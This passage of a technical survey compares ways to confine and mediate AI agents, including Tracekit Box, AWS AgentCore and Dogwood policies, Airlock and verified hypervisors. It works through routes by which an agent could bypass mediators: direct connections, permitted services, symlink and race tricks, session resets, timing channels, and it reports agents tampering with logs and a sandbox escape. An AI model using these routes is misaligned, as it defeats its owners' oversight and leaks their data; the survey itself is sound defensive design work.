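If the signer stops responding, Box refuses all further commands, connections and writes. It also stops the microVM if it cannot store an important record, such as the use of a key. At the end, the owner can export the signed records, and anyone can check offline that nobody has changed them. The records show which hosts the agent contacted, but not whether what it sent was harmless.

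#### Test results

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware, and all passed. In one, a program in the guest requested the cloud metadata address, and in another it put a placeholder in the wrong header. The whole test took 28.5 seconds, including downloading an image and starting the microVM. Checks of individual exits typically took tens of milliseconds, but Ghosh did not benchmark start-up, network throughput or the delay each decision adds.

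A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer allowed all 39 connections but flagged each for review. The two refusals came from Box's own rules, one for the metadata address and the other for an unlisted host that nobody approved.

Random testing revealed more. Ghosh wrote 15 tests that feed arbitrary input to code at the boundary, and they exposed nine bugs, six of them in the proxy. The most serious bug could have let an oddly formed request deliver a real key to a different website while the record named only the approved host. Even with the microVM working perfectly, this would have violated the second part of the complete-mediation assumption, because the proxy would have done something the signer had not allowed.

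Ghosh fixed all nine, but bugs like these are a good reason to keep the broker small. Box has about 25,600 lines of Go, most of which run on the host, and they have been tested and reviewed but not proved correct. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in Box and told it to escape.

Box would also need an addition for the report task, because the signer controls which hosts the agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. If the owner listed the mail provider and tied the mail key to it, the agent could send any number of emails to anyone. The owner could instead run a mail broker that accepts only typed requests and checks each one with a verified mediator, and make that broker the only mail host the agent can reach.

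### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services' AgentCore platform has both layers. Its Runtime hosts agents in isolated sessions, and its Gateway forwards tool calls and can check them against a policy. The owner has to configure the two so that the agent cannot bypass the Gateway.

#### What isolates a session

Each Runtime session has its own microVM, with separate processor, memory and files, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. By default, AWS shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes of inactivity or 8 hours in total, then clears its memory. Code Interpreter, a hosted tool that runs code for an agent, also gives each session a microVM. AWS also offers a version of Runtime that runs on ordinary virtual servers in the customer's account, where agents sharing a server are not isolated from one another.

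The microVM separates one session from the next but does not restrict code within a session. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that commands can access all the container's files and any secrets in the microVM. Any code there can also ask a metadata service for the credentials of the execution role, the identity under which the agent uses other AWS services. Because these credentials are ambient, AWS advises customers to give the role as few permissions as possible. For outside services such as Slack, AWS provides a separate credential manager that keeps keys out of the agent's code.

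#### Which traffic the Gateway checks

AWS made the Gateway's policy checks generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The owner writes rules in Cedar about who may call which tool and with what inputs. Once the owner attaches a policy, the Gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. The check runs outside the agent's code, so a manipulated agent cannot switch it off.

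The policy check covers only tool calls that go through the Gateway. If the agent's own code opens a connection from the Runtime, that connection bypasses the Gateway. In the default network mode, traffic to and from the agent uses public internet addresses, so a script in the Runtime could upload the private report without any policy check. AWS gives a similar warning about incoming traffic, noting that anyone who can call the Runtime directly bypasses the Gateway's controls.

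An owner can close most of these exits by connecting the Runtime to a private network. Such a network has no internet access by default, as AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains, and its firewall rules determine what the agent can contact. An agent deployed as a container still needs access to a few AWS services, including the S3 storage service, which holds parts of its software image. With unrestricted access to S3, a script might store the report in somebody else's account. AWS therefore recommends a rule that allows only reads from the one storage area the image requires.

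Code Interpreter has its own network settings. Despite its name, "Sandbox" mode can still reach S3, according to AWS's *Resource management*. An automated compliance rule, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, treats both Sandbox and Public mode as not private.

Box and AgentCore have nearly opposite strengths:

| Exit | Tracekit Box | AgentCore Runtime with Gateway |
|---|---|---|
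| Direct connection | Impossible, because there is no network card | Possible by default; the owner can restrict it in a private network |
| Credentials in the sandbox | Placeholders for protected keys | Execution role's credentials, available to any code |
| Request to an outside service | Checked by host | Checked by caller, tool, inputs and session history, if it uses the Gateway |
| Files after the job | Written back only after a decision on each file | Lost with the microVM unless the owner configures storage |

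Box tightly controls the agent's exits but cannot distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one. The Gateway can, but the owner is responsible for closing the other exits. AWS's documentation describes how AgentCore should behave, which is weaker evidence than an independent test of how it actually behaves.

#### What temporal policies add

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot express a limit of one email. In summer 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes conditions that test whether an event happened within some period, whether something has remained true since an event, how many events occurred, or the total of their amounts.

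These conditions cover much of the report policy. An example policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a bank transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The same pattern could allow the agent to email only the address that the directory returned for Alice.

The limit of one email is easier to get wrong. In an AWS example where each approval is good for a single transfer, the rule permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the approval. If the same rule governed email and the agent sent two requests at once, neither would have completed when the Gateway checked them, so both could pass. The rule would also permit a duplicate email if the first send timed out after delivery, because the history would contain no completed send. LeanGuard's reservations prevent that duplicate.

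InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) illustrates the first weakness with a spending cap of $5,000. Three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass if the rule adds up completed transfers. If the rule adds up requests instead, the third transfer fails. The report's owner should therefore write a rule that counts requests to send and forbids the second request.

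A Dogwood count applies only to one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a determined caller can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that AgentCore carries the original identifier in a signed token that an agent hosted in the Runtime cannot alter, so such an agent is less able to reset the count. But if the agent's code can obtain credentials that the Gateway accepts and call the Gateway directly, the agent becomes a caller and might choose a new identifier. A condition can also look back at most 24 hours, so in a session that stays active for longer, the count would no longer include the first email.

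InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support temporal rules, so an owner who adds one can no longer formally analyse the whole set of policies. An owner who wants both temporal rules and formal proof needs a system like LeanGuard, whose proof covers its operators for past events.

AWS also gives a healthcare example, in which an agent that has read a patient's record may not call an external service for the rest of the session. This is Schneider's rule against sending after reading. AWS claims the rule prevents leaks even when somebody manipulates the agent's prompts, but this holds only for calls through the Gateway. A script with internet access could still upload the record.

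### Permitted services with reach of their own

Even if every connection passes through the mediator, a permitted service can act for the agent in ways that the mediator does not check. Ghosh's example is the public service from which programs written in Go download libraries. The service fetches each library from the site given in the library's name, so an agent can send workspace data through it to a site of the agent's choosing. The mediator correctly admits the connection to the download service, but the later transfer starts from a machine that the proof does not cover.

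Ghosh's only remedy is a shorter list of permitted hosts. For the report task the list can be very short, because the owner can install the necessary Python packages before the job starts. If the script needs exchange rates, a broker can fetch one fixed page for it. The script then cannot choose the address or any other part of the request, so it has very little room to encode the report in the request.

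The agent's connection to the language model is harder to remove. When the agent runs inside the microVM, as it does in Box, it has to send the model whatever the model needs to read, which may include the private report. The model's provider is then part of the trusted base for secrecy, even though the proof does not depend on how the model behaves.

### Files that somebody trusts later

A file can also have an effect after the sandbox is gone. If the script could overwrite the original report, it could copy a salary from a private field into a public one. Sanitize would then select the public fields as usual and mark its output Public. Alice would receive the salary even though the mediator had enforced every rule, including the one that Sanitize's input must come from the report. Giving the script a copy prevents this, as long as the write-back policy blocks any change to the original.

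For coding agents, the danger is usually a file that another program executes. Many software projects contain instructions that a code-hosting service runs whenever somebody uploads a change, often with access to important keys. An agent that edits those instructions can act outside the sandbox without escaping it. Box requires the owner's explicit consent to change these files, or files that configure the next Box job or a developer's editor.

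No list of sensitive files can be complete, because somebody may run any program the agent has written. A developer who accepts a new function and runs the program gives the agent's code access to the developer's files, network and passwords. AgentCore's optional session storage carries a smaller version of this risk, because a file that a script plants there remains when AWS starts a new microVM for the same session.

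Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub deals with this by splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent edits the code inside Box with access to the model. The second runs and tests the edited code without access to any secrets. The third can change the repository but runs none of its code.

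## Protecting the mediator and verifying the isolation boundary

Closing the sandbox's exits helps only while the mediator behaves as its proof describes. The proof assumes that no other program changes the mediator's code, its rules or its record of past calls. If the report agent's script can reset that record from "sent" to "unsent", even a Dafny-verified mediator will send Alice a second email. Where the owner runs the mediator largely determines whether a deployment meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

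### Four places to run the mediator

The easiest place to run the mediator is in the agent framework's own process, as a function called before each tool. Any Python code in that process can replace the function, add a recipient to its rules or edit its log without exploiting a bug. Agenra's separation by object identity has this limit. The placement is reasonable for an agent with fixed tools and no interpreter, but not for the report agent. In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) proposes run-time checks inside the agent's execution context, but concedes that they may no longer constrain an agent that has already escaped.

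The owner can instead run the mediator as a separate process on the same machine, as Sandlock does with its supervisor. The kernel keeps the two processes' memory separate, so the script now needs a kernel bug or a careless permission to tamper with the mediator. For example, if both processes run under the same user account, the script may be able to overwrite the mediator's policy file.

If the agent has its own virtual machine, the mediator can run on the host, as the signer does in Tracekit Box. A script that takes over the guest kernel must then exploit a second bug to reach the host, as with any microVM. But an administrator of the host, or malware with the same rights, can reach the mediator directly.

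In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware protect the machine's memory and processor state from the host's operating system and hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines. If the mediator runs inside one, the host can still prevent the mediator from running but cannot read its passwords or rewrite its rules.

| Where the mediator runs | What the agent's code must compromise to reach it | Can a hostile host reach it? |
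|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Nothing further | Yes |
| Separate process, same kernel | The kernel, or a badly set permission | Yes |
| Host, outside the agent's virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor, the host kernel or the program that answers the guest | Yes |
| Separate confidential virtual machine | The software in that machine, the firmware or the processor | Not without compromising the same things |

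A log stored on the same machine as the mediator is exposed to the same attacks. *Airlock* reports that audits of recent incidents found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Copying each entry to another machine as the mediator writes it preserves the entries made before a compromise, but the attacker can still forge later ones.

Confidential hardware stops the host from interfering with the agent or the mediator, but if the two share one confidential machine, the agent's code can still attack the mediator from inside. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to treat an enclave, AWS's isolated environment for sensitive data, as a single trust zone, where an attacker who compromises one component has compromised the whole enclave.

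### Airlock's two virtual machines

Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft designed Airlock on the assumption that the agent controls its entire virtual machine and that the host may be helping it. The agent, its tools and its Linux kernel run in one confidential virtual machine. A second one, the Airlock VM, contains a supervisor that acts as mediator and broker. The supervisor holds the rules for files and network connections, the real credentials and the log.

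The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, whose firmware connects the two machines. Each machine supplies a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial software. The firmware checks the hashes, gives the pair a region of shared memory that the host cannot access, and removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards. The agent's machine then has only two devices for outside communication, one for messages and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both.

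A request for exchange rates follows much the same route as in Tracekit Box, with the supervisor acting as both proxy and signer. A script that controls the kernel in the agent's machine can bypass the program that forwards requests and write arbitrary data into the shared memory. But the supervisor treats everything written there as an untrusted request, so the script gains nothing unless the code that reads those requests has a bug.

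Before handing over the mail password, the owner can ask the platform for attestation, a signed statement about the software the Airlock VM started with and the VM's connection to the agent's machine. Attestation does not show that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has compromised it since startup.

Airlock also sends its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM, earlier records survive, except for the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. The attacker would still gain the credentials and control of the rules, so the log can help investigators but can't stop the attack.

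#### What Airlock trusts

The trusted base consists of the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM. *Airlock* describes this base as small. The interface is narrow, but the VM contains a complete Linux kernel as well as the supervisor, the file server and the logging service. The team added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system, some of them outside the trusted base, and does not claim to have formally verified them. Most of the bugs that Ghosh's random tests found in Tracekit Box were in its proxy, which does a similar job to Airlock's supervisor, so this kind of I/O code deserves particular suspicion.

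Like Tracekit Box, Airlock has no rules about an email's recipient or the source of its text, so the report's owner would also have to run an email mediator inside the Airlock VM. This would protect the mediator's one-email record from the agent's kernel and the host.

#### Measurements on emulated hardware

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential computing features was available when the team built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software. The speed figures are therefore approximate, and the tests could not show how well real hardware would protect the Airlock VM.

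On 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds in the baseline to 91.4 seconds. The baseline ran the same supervisor and agent together in one confidential machine. With the outside ledger, the average rose to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new encrypted connection waited 259 milliseconds for its record. The researchers did not assess whether the agents' answers were correct.

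Some operations slowed down much more. Message throughput was 51% to 70% lower than between two processes in one machine. *Airlock*'s abstract reports a loss of file performance under 15%, but that figure excludes programs that wait for every write to reach the disk. In the test of such writes, throughput fell by 35% and the typical delay was 2.5 times as long. That slowdown would matter for a database but not for a script that reads one report.

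#### What Airlock does not guarantee

*Airlock*'s guarantees do not cover the intent behind a permitted action, the correctness of the agent's output, misuse of an approved service, physical attacks or denial of service. Protecting stored files against a host that restores an old version requires a separate mechanism.

Covert channels also remain, because the agent's machine still has to contact the host when it reads the settings of its virtual devices. An agent that cooperates with a hostile host could encode the private report in the values or timing of those accesses. That would bypass the supervisor and break complete mediation. The hardware and firmware reduce such channels, but the paper does not claim to eliminate them.

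Nvidia is developing another version of the same separation. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes Sentry, an optional reference design that enforces rules on a data-processing unit, a separate processor that handles network traffic. In Nvidia's adversarial test, an AI reviewer wrongly approved one proposal to give an agent write access, but the OpenShell runtime rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This result concerns the deterministic policy check in OpenShell, which Airlock also uses, and provides little evidence about Sentry's hardware separation.

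### What a proof of isolation has to show

Wherever the owner places the mediator outside the agent's process, a kernel, hypervisor or firmware has to keep it apart from the agent. Researchers have verified several such systems. Two properties matter most for the mediator. Integrity means the agent's side cannot alter the mediator's private state, such as its rules or its record that Alice has already received an email. Confidentiality means the agent's side cannot learn that state, which includes the mail password.

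Integrity is a safety property, but confidentiality is not, so a run-time monitor cannot enforce it directly. A proof can establish it, usually by a method called noninterference. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two states of the whole system look the same to the agent. The proof must show that, for every step the system can take,

*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

Let *s* and *t* be two states that differ only in the mail password. If some operation copied the password's first letter into the agent's memory, the resulting states would look different to the agent, and the proof would fail. If no operation can create a difference visible to the agent, the agent never learns anything about the password. Real systems also have to let some information through, such as a reply to a request, so their theorems allow specified exceptions.

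#### seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers first proved it correct in 2009. Functional correctness, the property they proved, means that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows, whatever programs it runs. Later proofs established integrity and a form of noninterference, provided that whoever configures the system gives each component the right permissions. For some processors, another proof extends the result to the compiled program, which removes the C compiler from the trusted base.

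These proofs assume that the hardware works as documented. They also assume that the start-up code, some assembly code and the handling of processor caches are correct, since the main proof does not verify them. Devices that write directly to memory need separate restrictions. The properties proved differ between processors and configurations, so an owner has to check that the proof covers the build they plan to use.

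An owner could run the report agent and an ordinary copy of Linux in one seL4 compartment and the mediator in another. A bug in that copy of Linux would then expose only the agent's compartment. seL4 would only keep the compartments separate, and the mediator would still make the decisions about emails.

#### SeKVM

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is much larger than seL4, and its developers did not design it to be formally verified. A team at Columbia University built a modified version, SeKVM, which moves the code that controls virtual machines' memory and processor state into a small core. They proved that this core protects each virtual machine's data even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel. Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM in 2021 as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

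The proof assumes correct hardware. It also assumes that virtual machines encrypt the data they send to disks and networks, because the untrusted part of the host still handles that traffic. The proof covers both a model in which memory operations happen in order and one that allows the reordering that Arm processors perform. SeKVM is a research system, so its theorem does not apply to the KVM that most Linux servers use or to the Firecracker microVMs that run on it.

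#### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS uses a similar division commercially. Its Nitro Hypervisor schedules virtual machines and allocates their resources, but on servers with the Graviton5 processor it no longer has direct access to their data. It must request any operation that touches a virtual machine's memory or processor state from a smaller program beneath it, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which checks every request. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this division made the critical part small enough to verify.

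The team wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust because features of the full language would have made the engine harder to reason about. For each verified operation, a contract states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof shows the operation always finishes, satisfies its contract and never makes an invalid memory access. The team then connected these detailed contracts to a simpler model in which each operation is one step, much as Moon and Varshney connect a real framework to an abstract one, and proved confidentiality and integrity on that model. The proof assistant Isabelle checked about 330,000 lines of models and proofs.

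The announcements differ on how much of the engine this covers. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, claimed functional correctness for "all operations". In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a narrower list: the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility operations and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They had not yet verified the management of PCI devices, which include network cards and disks, or the virtual interrupt controller. The later, more specific account is safer to rely on. A bug in unverified device code could matter to a mediator because devices can provide a way into another machine's memory.

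In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi writes that the proof also assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. The independent security review that Wilson (2026) cites in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* took place in 2023, before AWS released the engine. For now, outsiders must rely mainly on AWS's own account of the result.

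#### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly can isolate code inside a single process. A compiler turns the program into machine code whose memory accesses stay within one region, and the program can open files or connections only through functions that a runtime provides. Both the compiler and the runtime need a proof, because correctly compiled code can still call a runtime function that opens the wrong file.

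vWasm, a compiler from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 2022, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces stays inside its sandbox. WaVe, a runtime from 2023, covers the other part. Its developers verified that its file and network functions preserve the memory protection and respect the sandbox's limits on access. They still had to trust the operating system that carries out those functions.

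Both are research systems, and neither result transfers to the WebAssembly engines in common use. The approach could suit the column-adding step in the report task if the owner has a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It is a poor fit for a coding agent that needs to install packages and start arbitrary Linux programs.

### Solver checks for one class of bug

A full functional proof can take years, so developers may prefer a tool that looks for one kind of fault. Blain presents COBALT, which uses the automatic solver Z3 to find arithmetic errors in C and C++ code. Blain proposes using it to check sandboxes before an agent runs in them.

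Suppose a program reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and computes the size as a 32-bit number. The largest such number is 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap around. If *n* = 2²⁸ + 1, the true size is 2³² + 16 bytes, but the program calculates 16. It then writes far beyond the memory it reserved, which may let an attacker take control. Z3 can search all values of *n* for such a case. If the program first requires *n* ≤ 2²⁸ − 1, the size is at most 2³² − 16, and Z3 can prove that it cannot overflow.

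This proof covers all inputs, but only for one calculation. It does not show that the program opens the right file, frees its memory correctly or checks permissions. COBALT also would not check for the bug in Tracekit Box's proxy that could have sent a key to the wrong website.

Blain's evaluation gives limited support for using the tool on agent sandboxes. Its four case studies cover two NASA flight-software frameworks, a cryptographic library and a message server. Z3 checked short, simplified versions of the suspicious arithmetic, which leave out checks elsewhere in the program that might make an overflow impossible. Blain acknowledges this limitation. The evaluation also did not measure how many faults the tool misses or how many of its warnings are false.

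Two details further weaken the reported results. Blain writes that the receiving security teams acknowledged every finding submitted, but lists both NASA cases only as disclosed. The check meant to confirm the repair of the wolfSSL cryptographic library tests whether a 32-bit number can exceed the largest 32-bit number, which is impossible in any program, repaired or not. PocketFlow's empty safety condition had the same fault.

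COBALT found a problem that wolfSSL's developers confirmed and fixed, and another that the message server's maintainers acknowledged, so such a tool may be worth running on a broker or a virtual machine monitor. The paper's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos model had escaped a sandbox during a controlled test. Anthropic did not publish the vulnerability, and Blain's claim that COBALT could have caught it depends on the unconfirmed assumption that the cause was an arithmetic error.

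### Timing channels and hardware faults

Even a complete proof of the isolation software relies on a simplified model of the machine. Programs on a real processor compete for caches and other shared parts, so one program can learn about another by measuring how long its own operations take. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) conclude that ordinary hardware and operating systems isolate processes too weakly to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. They specified and verified stronger timing isolation for hardware enclaves, aiming for each program to behave as if it had a computer to itself. Meeting that standard requires suitable hardware, not just better software.

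A timing channel lets the agent read data but not change it, so the agent could learn the mail password but could not alter the mediator's record of sent emails. Two cooperating programs can also use timing to communicate, so a script that has already read the report might pass it to a program with internet access running on the same processor.

AWS limits these channels by design. Its document *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' virtual machines never share the caches closest to a processor core or threads on the same core. This rules out attacks that depend on such sharing, but it is an engineering rule separate from the Isolation Engine's theorem.

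Hardware faults are a further exception. In some memory chips, a program that reads certain locations rapidly enough can flip bits in neighbouring ones, an attack known as Rowhammer. One flipped bit might change an entry in the mediator's rules without any software error. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this case. Hardware countermeasures make such attacks harder, but the owner has to trust them separately.

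### Verified isolation in production

The Nitro Isolation Engine is the clearest example of verified isolation that agents could use in production today. AWS released the first Graviton5 virtual machines in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026), and the engine is always on for them. Meta (2026) has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores and says it needs more processors because of agentic AI. But the agreement is for computing capacity and does not show that Meta uses the engine to isolate agents from their mediators.

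The proof covers isolation between virtual machines. If the report's owner runs the agent and the mediator in the same machine, this isolation protects both from other customers but does not protect the mediator from the agent. The owner could instead use two Graviton5 machines and allow the agent's machine to contact only the mediator's. The engine would then protect the mediator's memory, but the restriction on the agent's connections would still depend on AWS's networking, which the proof does not cover.

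AWS also offers a more convenient option for containers. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a service that gives each workload its own Firecracker microVM and, in a confidential mode, releases keys only after attestation. The Isolation Engine's theorem does not cover Firecracker. The service allows up to five sandboxes per virtual processor, so an owner worried about timing channels may prefer a separate machine for the mediator.

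## Writing tool rules and sandbox rules that agree

A mediator and a sandbox can each enforce their rules perfectly and still let the private report leak, because the owner has to express the same intention in two different sets of terms. The mediator's rules refer to tool names, recipients and amounts, while the sandbox's refer to paths, network addresses and system calls. The same file or server can have a different name in each, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

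### Where correct rules disagree

Suppose the report agent has a tool that attaches a file to a draft email. The tool runs outside the sandbox with the owner's rights, and the mediator allows any path that begins with `/work/`, a directory that the tool shares with the sandbox. The sandbox prevents the agent's script from opening `/home/owner/mail-password`, but the script can create `/work/notes.txt` as a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another path, in this case the password file. The agent then asks to attach `/work/notes.txt`. The path passes the mediator's check, the tool follows the link, and the password ends up in the draft. The sandbox does not block this because the script never opens the password file itself.

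The mediator checked a name, and the tool later looked up the file by that name. The usual fix is to replace the name with a handle, a reference to one particular object. A trusted program opens the file once and refuses to follow any link that leads out of `/work`. The mediator then decides whether the tool may read the open file. If so, the tool reads that same file through the handle, without looking up the path again.

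An open file can still change. If the script keeps running while the user reads and approves `/work/summary.txt`, it can overwrite the text with the raw report before the mail tool reads it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The mediator can prevent it by making its own copy of the file, then checking and sending that same copy. Agenra's handles also prevent it because they refer to stored values that nobody can alter.

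Network names cause a similar problem. The mediator may allow requests to `rates.example`, while a firewall rule for the sandbox lists a numeric address. Hosting companies often serve many websites from one address, so a rule that admits the exchange-rate service may also admit an unrelated site. If the service moves to a new address, the firewall blocks a request that the mediator allowed. Whoever controls the name can also point it at a machine inside the owner's network. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, the company's sandbox runtime for agents, OpenShell, blocks a connection when an approved name resolves to an internal or private address, until a developer explicitly lists that address.

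The owner can avoid most of these network mismatches by putting the check in the program that makes the connection, as Tracekit Box does with its proxy.

When a developer changes OpenShell's network rules, OpenShell closes web connections that it had kept open for reuse, so the new rules apply to the next request. But NVIDIA describes the control for raw streams as scoped to the connection, so a stream that is already open may continue after an owner withdraws a permission.

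### Deriving both policies from one declaration

The owner can also write the permissions once and generate both sets of rules from them. For the report task, the result might look like this:

| Declared permission | Tool rule | Sandbox rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Read may fetch this one report | The script gets a copy in `/work` |
| Email Alice once | Send to the directory's address, quota one | No network device, no mail password |
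| Fetch exchange rates | The broker may fetch one fixed page | Nothing beyond the channel to the broker |

The second row shows why the generator should not translate word for word. If it turned "may email Alice" into "may connect to the mail server", the script could bypass the mediator and email anyone. When a broker performs an effect, the sandbox should not be allowed to perform it directly.

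*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) also uses one declaration for both layers, but does so differently. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Its manifest declares a set *D* of capabilities, such as reading files or sending network traffic. A static analyser examines each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. The skill fails if that set contains anything outside *D*. At run time, a typed interface rejects any tool call whose capability is not in *D*. A solver also checks all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for violations. With ten capabilities and a limit of eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences.

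This suits a skill whose scripts exist in advance, but the report agent writes its Python during the task. If that code builds further code as it runs, a sound analyser may have to treat every effect as possible. Metere's containment property compares kinds of capability, so on its own it would not distinguish Alice's address from a stranger's. Metere is describing his own framework, and the software evidence is 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill.

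According to NVIDIA, OpenShell puts its sandbox rules in one file, with sections for the file system, processes and the network. Its network rules can specify a host, a port, the program making the request, and the method and path of a web request. The owner still has to make these rules consistent with those of any separate mediator.

Any shared declaration depends on an accurate description of each tool. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested a tool that deletes several objects at once but whose declaration lists only some of the deletions. The monitor checked only the declared effects, so it allowed an undeclared deletion. If such a tool deletes local files, the owner can run it in a sandbox that contains only the files named in the call, so an undeclared deletion fails.

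### Turning English requirements into formal rules

Most owners start with instructions in English. A language model can translate them into a policy language, but the result can look plausible and still grant access nobody intended. Tests cover only the requests somebody thought to try. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and then fail on other inputs. It also announces a framework that uses the solver Z3 to prove properties of policies written in Google's Common Expression Language.

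AWS offers this kind of translation for AgentCore. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a language model first writes Cedar rules from the administrator's description. A second program uses the tools' descriptions to generate a schema, which lists the valid tools and parameters. Cedar's validator then rejects rules that refer to anything outside the schema. Finally, Cedar Analysis turns each policy into a logical formula and checks it for mistakes, which the model tries to correct.

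*P*(*x*) means that the policy allows request *x*, and *P′* denotes a revised policy. The analysis consists of searches, each for a request with a particular property. The examples in the table come from AWS.

| Question | Search for | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rule allow anything? | *P*(*x*) | The customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum | No such request |
| Can the rule refuse anything? | ¬*P*(*x*) | The order is at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 | No such request |
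| Does a prohibition cancel a permit? | A permitted request that no prohibition blocks | Gold customers may have refunds under $100, but a second rule forbids theirs under $500 | No such request |
| Does a revision allow more? | *P′*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*) | An exception for limited editions now applies only above 200 items | An order for 73 limited-edition items |

The revision in the last example makes the policy as a whole allow more, even though it adds a condition, because the condition narrows an exception. The solver considers every possible request, so it does not depend on anyone guessing the number 73. AWS runs a similar analysis on the whole policy set when an administrator attaches it to a Gateway, and refuses the operation if it finds an error. AWS reports that the feedback makes generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

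#### The requirement that nobody wrote

Suppose the generated report policy permits `send_email` when the recipient is Alice and has no rule about the body. It allows some requests, refuses others, and has no conflicting rules. It passes every check in the table, but it lets the agent send Alice the raw report. A solver can compare a policy only with the formulas it is given, and nobody supplied one about the body. This is a specification gap, like the empty safety condition in PocketFlow, which also passed verification.

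Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, add a language model reviewer to look for such gaps. Their system prompts one model to write Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any policy documents. Cedar's tools check the rules for syntax errors, schema errors and contradictions, and the reviewer, a separate model, checks whether they match the English text. This review may find a missing requirement, but it does not prove that the rules match the text.

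Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had already programmed 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues added rules that a model had copied from that code to the generated policy, then replayed recorded runs through the combined policy. It blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record, depending on the setting.

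These figures include ordinary tasks, in which the user wanted the change. In one group of ordinary runs, the policy blocked all 89 that attempted a write. Many of the refusals came from two rules, which required the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write and to get confirmation. A live agent could have met these conditions after a refusal, but the recorded runs could not change. The experiment therefore shows that the policy covers many situations, but not whether it allows the right actions. Mondl and colleagues, who measured only coverage, warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

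#### AutoCedar's reviewed target

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, fix the meaning of the requirements before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, who may be a person or another language model, approves small pieces one at a time. The process has three stages:

1. AutoCedar builds the schema, which determines what the rules can mention.
2. It has a model translate each requirement into a short Cedar condition, and the reviewer compares that condition with its source sentence. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar computes two kinds of limit. A floor contains requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling contains the most that the policy may allow.
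3. A model writes a policy, and a solver checks it against the floors and ceilings. If the check fails, the model receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It cannot change the target.

For one kind of action, let *L* be all requests in its floors and *U* all requests that its ceilings allow. The policy passes if

*L* ⊆ {*x* : *P*(*x*)} ⊆ *U*.

If the requirements are "the agent may email Alice", "nobody may email confidential text" and "refuse everything else", the last one makes the list complete, so *L* and *U* are both the set of emails to Alice without confidential text. If the model omits the second requirement, the solver can return an email to Alice containing the raw report, with the instruction to tighten. When the requirements don't make clear whether a list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide, which reveals some omissions.

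A mistake in the first stage is harder to catch. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who lets her band download an album. If the schema gives each user only a role called "band member", the policy will admit members of any band. Later checks can't detect this because they all use the same schema. The schema has to record which band made the album.

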